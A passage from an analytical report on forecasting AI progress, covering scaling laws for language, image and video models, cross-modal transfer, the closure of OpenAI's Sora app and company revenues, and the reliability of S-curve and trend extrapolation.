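Here x is either the amount of computing or the size of the model. L_inf is the irreducible loss, or floor, and the second term is the reducible loss. The constant x0 sets the scale, and the exponent a sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as x grows. Ten times the computing multiplies the reducible loss by 10^-a. The table shows the results of the fitted formulas for an increase in computing from one to ten petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second).

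| Training data | Exponent a | Fall in reducible loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | No floor fitted | 10% |
| Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | 1% |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% | 5% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32% | 17% |

The scaling law has the same form in every row, but the loss falls at different rates as compute grows. Halving the reducible loss would take about 140 times as much compute for video and about 1,000 times as much for images.

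Language has the smallest exponent, but it isn't directly comparable with the others. Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate the irreducible loss for language even from the largest models of the time, so its 10% is a fall in total loss, while the other figures cover only reducible loss. Measured by total loss, language improved faster than video, and images hardly improved because about 94% of their loss was already irreducible.

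A model can still become more useful when its loss is near its floor. The larger picture models had almost stopped improving at prediction, but when the researchers retrained them to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, bigger models kept making fewer errors, with no sign of levelling off. The last small reductions in loss apparently came from learning much of what a model needs to tell one object from another. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a modality has reached its limit, and equal falls in loss needn't bring equal gains in usefulness.

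### Scaling laws for image and video generators

The picture models of 2020 predicted one colour value at a time. Diffusion models learn to remove noise instead, and for years researchers knew much less about how they scale. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six diffusion models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters at the video company Luma AI. The loss fell as predictably as it does for language models.

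The best use of a computing budget differed greatly between language and images, though. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. The usual rule for language is about 20 tokens of data per parameter. For image diffusion, where a token is a small patch of a picture, the best ratio was about 200. At these ratios, a language model with a billion parameters would need about 20 billion tokens, and an image model of the same size would need about 200 billion, or about 195 million pictures at 512 by 512 pixels.

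A shortage of data could therefore affect the two modalities differently, as the separate-curves view predicts. It wouldn't necessarily harm image models more, because they also tolerate repeated data better. Doubling the training data beyond the optimal amount raised their loss by less than 0.5%, compared with about 4% for the largest model in one family of language models.

*Chimera* (2026) allows a closer comparison, because its developers used one design for both pictures and short video clips. They fitted a formula with separate terms for model size N and amount of data D:

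L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the floor. If a developer always divides the budget optimally, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent ab / (a + b). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted the same formula to language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), this time with a floor.

| Training data | a | b | Exponent for computing | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the computing |
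|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Pictures (Chimera) | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Video (Chimera) | 0.330 | 0.394 | 0.18 | 34% |

These speeds are much closer together than those of 2020. The fitted floors for pictures and video are also nearly equal, at 0.126 and 0.124, although Chimera's developers think this partly reflects the shared design. Similar percentages don't mean similar progress, because cutting the reducible loss by 30% in predicting words isn't the same achievement as cutting it by 30% in removing noise from a video. This weakens the case that a supporter of the single-curve view could make from the table, that all three modalities respond to computing in almost the same way.

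The exponents are also sensitive to which models are included in the fit. Chickering and colleagues fitted their data with and without the smallest model. Including it gives an exponent of 0.037 and a floor of 0.39, while excluding it gives an exponent of 0.014 and a floor close to zero. Both fits give a loss of about 0.615 at 10^21 operations, and they still agree to within 2% at 10,000 times as much computing. No experiment of a realistic size could therefore distinguish the curve that levels off from the one that barely does. The ceilings of fitted S-curves are hard to determine for the same reason.

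Total loss is a safer basis for comparison. At around 10^21 operations, the formulas from both projects imply that ten times as much computing would cut an image model's total loss by about 3%, even though the exponents in those formulas differ by a factor of four or more.

There is less evidence for video, and it is newer. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of models trained only on driving footage, describes scaling laws for video diffusion as still missing. Chimera's video runs used five-second, low-resolution clips, and the largest used about 10^21 operations. The results suggest that video benefits slightly more than pictures from larger models, perhaps because a video model has to track movement as well as appearance. The estimate's uncertainty range includes an even split between model size and data.

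A single loss figure also doesn't describe everything an image generator does. Chickering and colleagues found that several measures of picture quality improved predictably with more computing, but each had its own best balance of model size and data. Data should grow faster than the model for FID, which compares collections of pictures, but more slowly than the model for CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. If two abilities of one image model scale differently, even a single curve for "image generation" is a simplification.

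### Training one model on several modalities

Models trained on text and pictures together can show whether one modality helps another, and in early results the help was modest. Henighan and colleagues measured how much easier a caption became to predict when the model also had the picture. A 32 by 32 pixel picture gave their best models only two or three words' worth of information about the caption.

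Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong ran a larger experiment in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained some models on text alone and others on the same text plus material containing pictures, equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the text. They used the fitted curves to estimate how much more compute the mixed models needed to predict text as well as a text-only model.

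| Added material with pictures | Extra computing if it had no effect on text | Estimated extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 16.9% |

The added material helped with text, since the last two columns differ, but it helped less than more text would have. Each unit of computing used on it replaced about half a unit of text training in the first row and a little over a third in the last. A company that wanted only a better text model would do better to train without the pictures.

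Even this small benefit may come from extra text rather than the pictures, because the added material also contained captions and whole illustrated documents. *More Than Seeing* (2026) tests this by replacing the pictures with meaningless padding while keeping the text, design and training settings the same. Real pictures improved the prediction of text that accompanied them, and the advantage grew with the amount of computing, but they hardly changed the prediction of ordinary text.

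Transfer was clearer in one narrow skill, spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues gave their models puzzles about mazes and maps described entirely in words. The models that had trained on pictures did better, and their lead widened as the models grew to 3 billion active parameters. They seem to have learned something about space from pictures that was hard to learn from text, but average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same.

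Modalities can also compete for a model's limited capacity. A law from Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), which *NaViL* (2025) summarises, adds a term for how modalities interact to the ordinary scaling formula. The term is positive when two modalities interfere and negative when they help each other. Aghajanyan's team tested the law with a 30-billion-parameter model for speech and text, which did better than separate models for each. But *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) cites evidence that jointly trained models often rely too heavily on text.

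Chimera shows a mild conflict between pictures and video. For a given amount of computing, its picture loss was lowest with three or four pictures per clip, while its video loss was lowest with one, the most video-heavy mix tested. No single mix minimized both losses, but the penalty for a mix in between was small, and the choice of model size mattered much more. Picture loss was also slightly worse at five pictures per clip than at four, which hints that some video helps with pictures.

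### Do text and image models learn the same things?

Separate models could also become more alike without sharing data. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as models grow, their representations converge on a common description of the world, whether the models learned from text, pictures or sound.

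One test of this uses a set of captioned pictures. A vision model finds the pictures most similar to a photograph of a beagle, for example, and a language model finds the captions most similar to the beagle's caption. The researchers then count how many items appear on both lists. The overlap with vision models tended to be greater for larger language models. It was still small, reaching about 16% in the original study, although the overlap between two unrelated models would be only about 1%.

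*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the idea with a wide range of models. It also finds that the models' agreement reflects fine distinctions people make when matching pictures with captions.

The result depends heavily on how many pictures are in the test, though. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increases the number from 1,024 to millions and finds that vision and language models then agree much less about an item's closest neighbours. In a small collection, both models may match a beagle to the only other dog, but in a huge one they choose different beagles from among thousands. Agreement stayed stable when the list of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, at 1% of all items. Two vision models kept agreeing even on the closest matches. Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories more than details.

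Measures that compare all of a model's representations at once have a different problem. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, which can raise the similarity score even when the models have little in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this across 204 pairs of vision and language models. After this correction, most of the apparent overall convergence disappears, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remains. The same is true of video models.

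*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three modalities and argues that models of other modalities converge toward language models more than language models converge toward them. If so, language may be a good common format for connecting modalities. The paper proposes that this happens because language compresses experience into reusable parts, but the evidence for that mechanism is still indirect.

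Convergence doesn't show that progress in one modality causes progress in another. Two surveyors mapping the same island will produce increasingly similar maps as they improve, even if they never meet. Convergence does make the models easier to connect, though. Many systems that answer questions about pictures join a finished vision model to a finished language model through a small connecting layer, then train the combination briefly. If the two models had nothing in common, joining them would probably take much more training.

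### Tasks that video models weren't trained for

Language models became general partly because learning to predict text also taught them to translate, summarise and answer questions. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that video models are starting to become general at visual tasks in a similar way. They gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then looked for the answer in the video it generated. For a maze, the video should show something moving along the correct path. Veo 3 could also outline objects, find edges, edit pictures and simulate tool use, although its developers hadn't explicitly trained it for any of these tasks.

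Other researchers have since found similar abilities in medicine. According to *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), video generators have outlined organs in CT scans and predicted later stages of a scan. In the study's own tests, the models of that time did fairly well on short tasks that depended on local detail, but were unreliable when a task needed a long chain of causes, exact geometry or abstract logic.

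Veo may also have seen examples of tasks it was "not explicitly trained for", since a very large collection of video probably includes people solving mazes and tracing outlines. Google's service can use a language model to rewrite a user's instructions before passing them to Veo, so the language model could be responsible for some of the success.

If the result holds up, it shows transfer between visual tasks but doesn't show transfer between vision and language. It would justify replacing many curves for separate visual skills with a single curve for vision. That curve could still have its own speed and ceiling, so the result is as consistent with separate curves for each modality as with a single curve for all of AI.

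Transfer from language to vision has been uneven. Language models seem to have improved spelling and layout in generated images, but Claude's strength in programming didn't fully carry over to tests of video and physical scenes.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues gives a clue about which abilities carry over. Language models often do better when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Adding three examples raised the largest mixed model's average score on 21 visual tests by 2.4 percentage points, with most of the gain in spatial reasoning. Examples made no difference, or did harm, when the model had to recognise fine detail or read text in a picture. They can help a model work out how objects in a picture are related, but they can't supply details it missed.

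### Three kinds of link

Any of three links between modalities could explain why several improve at once, and each supports a different forecast.

| Link | Do the curves rise together? | Do they slow together? |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs: chips, money and researchers | Yes, while the total supply grows | Yes, if the supply stops growing |
| Common methods | Yes, but often with a delay | Only if the shared method runs out everywhere and nothing replaces it |
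| Transfer | Yes, even if a company invests in only one | Partly, because each modality can still improve from its own data |

Unrelated technologies can appear to progress together because they share an input. Suppose companies quadruple the computing they use for both pictures and video every year. With the Chimera exponents, the reducible loss would fall by about 20% a year for pictures and 22% for video. If computing then only doubled each year, those figures would drop to 11% and 12%. Both curves would slow in the same year, even though neither modality was close to a ceiling and nothing had transferred between them. When the supply of computing is fixed, sharing it can instead make the modalities' progress diverge, because products compete for chips.

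Chimera is another example of methods shared between modalities. It takes much of its design from recent language models, including a form of attention (the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another) that needs less computing, and a system of "experts" in which each token uses only a seventh of the experts in a layer. When trained on the same data and objective as a model based on Wan 2.1, an existing video generator, Chimera reached the same loss with 6.8 times less computing. The new attention design and the experts together account for a factor of about 2.4, and the rest came from changes to the connections between layers and a better way of setting learning rates for models of different sizes.

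If computing were quadrupling every year, that factor of 2.4 would equal about eight months of growth. Visual models gained it because researchers had already developed the main ideas for text, not because training a model on more text made it better at pictures. Sharing ideas in this way tends to produce similar steps in different modalities at different dates, which fits the successive-curves view. A slowdown in one modality therefore needn't spread to the others, since a method that has stopped producing gains in text may have only just been applied to video.

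Transfer is the only one of the three that would make the modalities a single technology in a strong sense. If it were large, a company that invested only in language would still get better pictures and videos, and a lagging modality could catch up without much data of its own. Controlled experiments so far show a limited effect, strongest for spatial reasoning and close to zero for ordinary text. These experiments used models with at most a few billion active parameters, and the benefit to spatial reasoning grew with size, so transfer could matter more in the far larger models that companies sell.

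To measure transfer at that scale, a company would have to improve a model's language training while holding its visual data, design and total visual training constant, then check whether the pictures it generates got better.

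## What deployment shows for each modality

A company can close a popular product while the technology behind it keeps getting better, because adoption depends on price, reliability, habit, law and the number of chips the company can spare, as well as on capability.

Video costs far more to generate than text. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* gives a price of up to $10 for 750,000 words from GPT-5 and $1 for a ten-second clip from Sora 2, OpenAI's video model. At those prices, enough text for an hour of reading at 250 words a minute would cost about 20 cents, while an hour of new video would cost $360. The real gap is smaller, because reasoning models also produce billed text that users never see, and thousands of people can watch the same clip. Even so, a company can afford to give away far more text than video.

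Unreliable output raises the price further. If only one clip in four comes out as the user wanted, a usable ten seconds costs $4 instead of $1. A wrong sentence is much easier to fix than a bad clip because the user can edit it.

Even a capable model may not suit the work people want to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's models had always done best in programming competitions, but that it had neglected the messy code programmers work with every day. Habit also affects which products people use. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that Sora's app had about 5 million monthly users, compared with 3 billion for Instagram and 2 billion for TikTok, where people already watched AI videos.

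Legal and social objections can grow as a model improves, because a more realistic model makes more convincing copies of real people. OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from families and an actors' union, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for making and sharing short videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described Sora 2 as more realistic and physically accurate than earlier systems. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot* reports that the app reached a million downloads in five days, although it ran only on iPhones and new users needed an invitation. ChatGPT had taken longer to reach a million.

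Sora's early growth didn't last. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites figures from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Downloads count only new users, but overall use fell too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app grew to about a million users and then dropped to around 500,000. These are probably daily users, since Sacra's monthly figure is much higher.

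Sora also earned very little. People had spent about $1.4 million in the app by January, including $540,000 in December, its best month. That total excludes what developers paid to use Sora in their own products.

Outside estimates of Sora's running costs differ by a factor of 15. Forbes estimated $15 million a day in autumn 2025, according to Windows Central. Forbes assumed that a quarter of 4.5 million users each posted ten videos a day, and that each video took 40 minutes of chip time at just under $2 an hour. That works out to about $1.30 per video. The number of videos is the most doubtful assumption, since few people keep making ten a day. Sacra repeats the $15 million without marking it as an estimate. The Wall Street Journal later reported about $1 million a day, which would pay for about 770,000 videos at $1.30 each.

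Even at the lower figure, users' total spending in the app by January would have covered less than a day and a half of running costs. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reports that users could make 30 free videos a day and paid $4 for about ten more. If each video cost $1.30, OpenAI spent $39 a day on a user who took the whole free allowance and lost another 90 cents on every extra video. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called the economics "completely unsustainable", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that advertising could cover the cost of the chips.

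In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The Disney deal ended too, and no money had changed hands, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The app closed on 26 April. The developers' version closes on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*.

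OpenAI told CNN (2026) that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. It said the Sora team would keep researching how to simulate the physical world, but for robotics.

How much OpenAI saved by closing the app depends on which cost estimate is closer. At $1 million a day, Sora's running costs would have been less than 1% of OpenAI's operating loss, which was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $111 million a day. Saving that much would hardly justify giving up a $1 billion investment. But developing the next video model also takes chips and researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cancelled all its training runs for new video models and moved computing power to coding, business customers and AI agents, where Anthropic was a growing threat.

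### Video without Sora

ByteDance, Google and other companies set new records in video generation around the time Sora closed, so Sora's falling downloads in the winter were not a sign that video generation had reached a technical ceiling.

Copyright doesn't explain the difference between Sora and its rivals. Сега's *OpenAI спря приложението си за генериране на видео Sora* notes that Seedance caused its own scandal in February with realistic videos of Hollywood characters, but ByteDance kept developing it.

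Some customers pay for generated video. Kuaishou said it earned more than $20 million from its Kling models in December 2025, a rate of $240 million a year. That one month's revenue was about 14 times what people had spent in Sora's app since its launch. Kling sells mainly to people who make videos for a living or for an audience, while Sora's app depended on people making videos for fun.

Google and ByteDance also had reasons to keep going that OpenAI lacked. They own YouTube and TikTok, where creators can use a video generator and viewers already come to watch. OpenAI had to build a new social network around its model.

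### Language and coding

ChatGPT grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion in December, according to OpenAI figures in Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). Paying subscribers grew from 50 million to more than 100 million over the same period. The December figure includes business subscriptions, but in February OpenAI listed 9 million paid business accounts separately. If the 50 million didn't include those accounts, subscriptions rose by about 70% rather than doubling.

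OpenAI's agents grew much faster from a smaller base. Its coding agent, Codex, had fewer than a million weekly users in February and 5 million in early June, as 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. In mid-July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office work, together had 8 million. By the end of September they had more than 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

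OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.6, just before the July jump. On the same day, it also moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, which made the agents easier to find. We can't tell from user numbers how much of the growth came from the better model.

Anthropic's revenue is the clearest measure of demand for language models, because the company sells almost nothing else. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives quarterly figures of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion.

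Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third. If revenue follows a logistic curve, shrinking gains mean it has passed the midpoint, and Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may be close to saturation. But competition could also explain the slowdown. OpenAI had cut prices aggressively, and its own revenue grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). One slower quarter at one company isn't much evidence that demand for language models has levelled off.

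The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue also vary. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI told investors that the figure was about $50 billion at the end of September, while another report put it at $70 billion. If revenue grew steadily by 50% a quarter, September alone would have brought in about $3.8 billion, or $46 billion a year, which is much closer to the figure given to investors.

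Low prices also encourage adoption. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI, more than its revenue, and $567 million for Anthropic. OpenAI might have fewer users if it charged enough to cover its costs, while Anthropic's customers already pay for nearly all of its spending.

### Images, speech and music

The figures for other modalities are older and less complete. OpenAI said in April 2025 that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures with ChatGPT's new image generator in its first week or so. That was a burst of curiosity after a launch, so it is weak evidence of regular use. ChatGPT subscriptions include text, pictures and voice, so it is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from pictures.

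The best evidence of deployment in speech and music comes from specialist companies' own statements. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, said it ended 2025 with annual recurring revenue of more than $330 million. In November 2025, Suno said its annual revenue from generated music was $200 million. Private companies can choose which month's revenue to multiply by 12 and when to publish the result, so these figures are less reliable than those in Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator.

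| Modality | Users of a leading product | Annual rate of revenue | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code | ChatGPT: over 1.2 billion a week (December 2026) | Anthropic: $67 billion (third quarter of 2026) | About 13 cents for 10,000 words |
| Images | ChatGPT: over 130 million in about a week (April 2025) | Part of general subscriptions | About 3 cents a picture |
| Video | Sora: about 1 million at its peak | Kling: $240 million (December 2025) | $6 to $24 a minute |
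| Speech | – | ElevenLabs: over $330 million (end of 2025) | Mostly subscriptions |
| Music | – | Suno: $200 million (November 2025) | Mostly subscriptions |

The revenue column exaggerates the gap because Anthropic's figure is much more recent than the others. But even in the first quarter of 2026, its revenue ran at about $19 billion a year, roughly 24 times that of Kling, ElevenLabs and Suno combined. Those three aren't the whole market for video, speech and music, but the difference is too large for a few missing competitors to explain.

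The size of each market doesn't reflect how close the technology is to its ceiling. Synthetic speech has sounded nearly as natural as human speech in short read passages since 2017, yet it brings in a small fraction of the revenue that AI coding does. Businesses pay programmers far more than they pay voice actors, so even an imperfect coding agent can be worth more to them than a nearly perfect synthetic voice.

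### Competition for chips

Most of these products run on the same kinds of chip, and Axios reports that all the leading AI companies are short of them. When OpenAI's image generator became popular in March 2025, the company took computing power from research, including research on language models, to keep the generator running. Brockman called this "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. A year later, chips were moved from video to language models.

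Suppose a company has 1,000 chips. Each earns $4 an hour from coding or $1.50 an hour from video, where a $1 clip takes 40 minutes of chip time. Coding demand fills only 600 chips, so video gets the other 400. A year later, the company has 1,500 chips and its coding and video models are both twice as good, but coding demand would now fill 2,000 chips, so video gets none. A chart of users would show coding rising and video falling to zero, even though the two models had improved equally.

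Brockman told Kantrowitz about a similar choice. He said OpenAI didn't have enough computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He said Sora was "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, so keeping it meant developing two separate kinds of model. OpenAI kept image generation because it uses the GPT design, and Brockman said the same about speech.

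This helps explain why OpenAI dropped video and kept pictures. Pictures are cheaper and more popular, and they benefit from work OpenAI is already doing on its main models. If other companies make the same choice, modalities that fit into a language model will keep getting investment, while those that need a separate model will have to earn enough to cover their own costs. Brockman had an obvious interest in presenting the closure as a plan rather than a failure, but the decision to keep image generation fits his account.

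More chips won't necessarily end the competition, because demand is growing too. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, traffic on OpenAI's agents reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and its engineers had to find ways to serve more people with the same chips. In June Brockman had predicted that the world wouldn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He had a reason to say so, since OpenAI was raising money for data centres. But Anthropic, which doesn't sell a video generator, has also committed to buying at least $269 billion of computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

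Commercial decisions can eventually affect capability too. OpenAI's video models stopped improving when it cancelled their training runs, but the best video models kept getting better because Google and ByteDance continued training theirs. If those companies also moved their chips to coding, progress would slow even if video models were still far from a technical limit.

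## What each answer does to a forecast

Forecasters who disagree about the shape of AI progress will extend the same records in different ways. On the single-curve view, the forecaster pools the records, giving each modality or skill its own starting level but estimating one shared rate of improvement from all the data. On the separate-curves view, each record gets its own rate and perhaps its own ceiling. On the successive-curves view, the forecaster estimates how much present techniques can still add, then assigns a probability to the arrival of a new one. Ge and colleagues say their forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to people who know the field.

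### Catching up from a hundred times behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A horizon that is 100 times shorter must double about 6.6 times (log2(100)) to reach the level the leading skills have today.

At a pooled rate of one doubling every four months, closing the gap takes about 27 months. If the skill instead improves at the rate METR found for Tesla's self-driving system, 0.6 doublings a year, it takes about 11 years. The rate matters much more than the size of the gap. A skill that is only 40 times behind would still take 21 months or 9 years to catch up. Even then, it would only have reached today's best level, and the leaders will have improved further.

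Now suppose that the skill improves at 0.6 doublings a year, but that a new technique would make its horizon 16 times longer at once. That is worth four doublings. The other 2.6 take 4.4 years at the old rate, so the skill can't catch up before then, and without the technique it needs the full 11 years. The forecast depends on the chance that the technique arrives in any given year:

| Chance of arrival each year | Chance of catching up within 4.4 years | Median time to catch up |
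|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 11.1 years |
| 10% | 37% | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 51% | 4.4 years |

Few people could say with confidence whether the right figure is 5% or 15%, because AI has had only a handful of breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, too few to estimate a yearly rate. This method shows more clearly where the uncertainty is, but it doesn't remove it.

### When a task needs several abilities

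Many forecasts depend on more than one ability. To run a small film studio, for example, an AI system might need to write scripts, generate video, generate speech, compose music and manage a long project. Suppose each of these five abilities has a 50% chance of being good enough by some date.

If five abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving and all follow one curve, they arrive together or not at all, so the chance of having all five is also 50%. If they are independent, the chance of having all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

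The truth is probably in between. Suppose half of the uncertainty about each ability comes from common causes, such as the supply of chips, and half is specific to that ability. An ability then arrives in time if its own good luck exceeds the shared bad luck. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped, the shared bad luck and the five abilities' own luck are six independent draws from the same bell curve. All five abilities arrive in time only if the shared bad luck is the smallest of the six, which happens one time in six.

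The last column shows how long we would have to wait for an even chance of having all five abilities, assuming a standard deviation of three years in each ability's arrival date.

| How the abilities are linked | Chance of all five by the date | Extra wait for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| They move together | 50% | None |
| Half of the uncertainty is common | 17% | 2.4 years |
| They are independent | 3% | 3.4 years |

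Shared inputs and transfer between modalities push the answer towards the top row. Competition for chips pushes it the other way, and could even reduce the chance of having all five to below 3%.

Which row to use depends on whether a delay in one ability makes a delay in another more likely, and correlations between models' test scores don't measure that.

The effect reverses for a forecast that needs only one of the five. The chance that at least one arrives is 50% if they move together and 97% if they are independent. A forecaster who believes the curves are separate should therefore expect the first of several dangerous abilities sooner, and the complete replacement of an occupation later, than one who believes in a single curve.

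### Estimating a ceiling too early

A forecaster who believes in separate ceilings has to estimate them, often before growth has begun to slow. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that three exact readings are enough to determine a logistic curve. If the readings are equally spaced and u1, u2 and u3 are 1 divided by each of them, the ceiling A follows from:

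1 / A = (u1 × u3 - u2²) / (u1 + u3 - 2 × u2)

The logistic curve from the start of this account, with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 6, has values of 4.74, 11.92 and 26.89 in years 3, 4 and 5. Those readings give back the correct ceiling. The next table shows what the formula gives if the first two readings are exact and only the last one is slightly wrong:

| Error in the last reading | Estimated ceiling | Estimated midpoint |
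|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 50 | Year 5.1 |
| 5% too low | 68 | Year 5.5 |
| None | 100 | Year 6.0 |
| 5% too high | 183 | Year 6.8 |
| 10% too high | 856 | Year 8.6 |
| 12% too high | No ceiling | None |

A 10% error in one reading can put the estimated ceiling anywhere from half the true value to more than eight times it. A 12% error can make the readings rise faster than an exponential, so that no logistic curve passes through them. METR's error bars are far wider than 12%.

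More readings help, but less than we might hope if they all come from early in the curve. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy readings before its midpoint, the last when the curve had reached 27% of its ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04.

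Those averages make the method look better than it is. The program allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, so a forecaster who ignored the readings and guessed the midpoint, 1, would have been exactly right. The researchers also warn that any single trial is far more uncertain than the averages suggest.

Their more basic objection is that real growth needn't be logistic. Their example is a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even perfect measurements taken before that point could not be used to estimate the ceiling. Something like this could happen to a language model if text were plentiful until the year it ran out. Fitting a logistic curve would still produce a definite ceiling, but the number would come from the formula, not the data.

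### How S-curve forecasts have done

Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Their best-known example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak, but production kept rising, although oil is finite and the data are plentiful. Such forecasts also failed during the covid pandemic. One paper from July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections, but the count was at least ten times that by September 2021.

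These are chosen examples, and not all of the oil forecasts came from fitted S-curves, so they don't give a failure rate. Forecasts can also change what happens. According to *Predictability* (2020), fits to Spain's early covid data gave only a 26% chance that the epidemic would peak. It peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, which may be why. Even fits to data that included the peak left about three months of uncertainty over when the epidemic would end.

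Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves professionally, is more optimistic. His *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) gives a rule of thumb. If the data cover about half of the curve and each reading is accurate to about 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), for which he and Alain Debecker made about 35,000 fits to simulated data. The 1994 abstract gives the confidence as 90%.

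The simulated data followed logistic curves, which real data may not. A forecaster also has to know that the data cover half of the curve, but whether AI is halfway to a ceiling is usually in dispute. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, notes that some researchers don't trust any estimate of a ceiling made before the midpoint.

Modis agrees that the fits are biased. Fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, so he runs several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. The error was within his stated margin, and he attributes it to bad luck.

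Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets resistance early. That advice would have helped with the single logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, because later models soon passed the curve's ceiling.

S-curves can also forecast too high. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted one to a language model's scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, during its first 80,000 training steps. The curve matched those scores well but overshot the score at 1.4 million steps by about 11 percentage points. This is only one test, and the curve tracked training steps instead of dates, but the result is a reason not to assume that every fitted ceiling is too low.

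### How trend forecasts have done

The record of simple trend forecasts is better documented. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they pretended to be at some past date, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it. This produced 8,212 forecasts they could check, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead.

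In the simplest version of their model, each year's cost equals last year's cost, plus a steady trend, plus a random shock, all on a logarithmic scale. Shocks don't cancel out, so a bad year moves every later year too. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to:

h + h² / m

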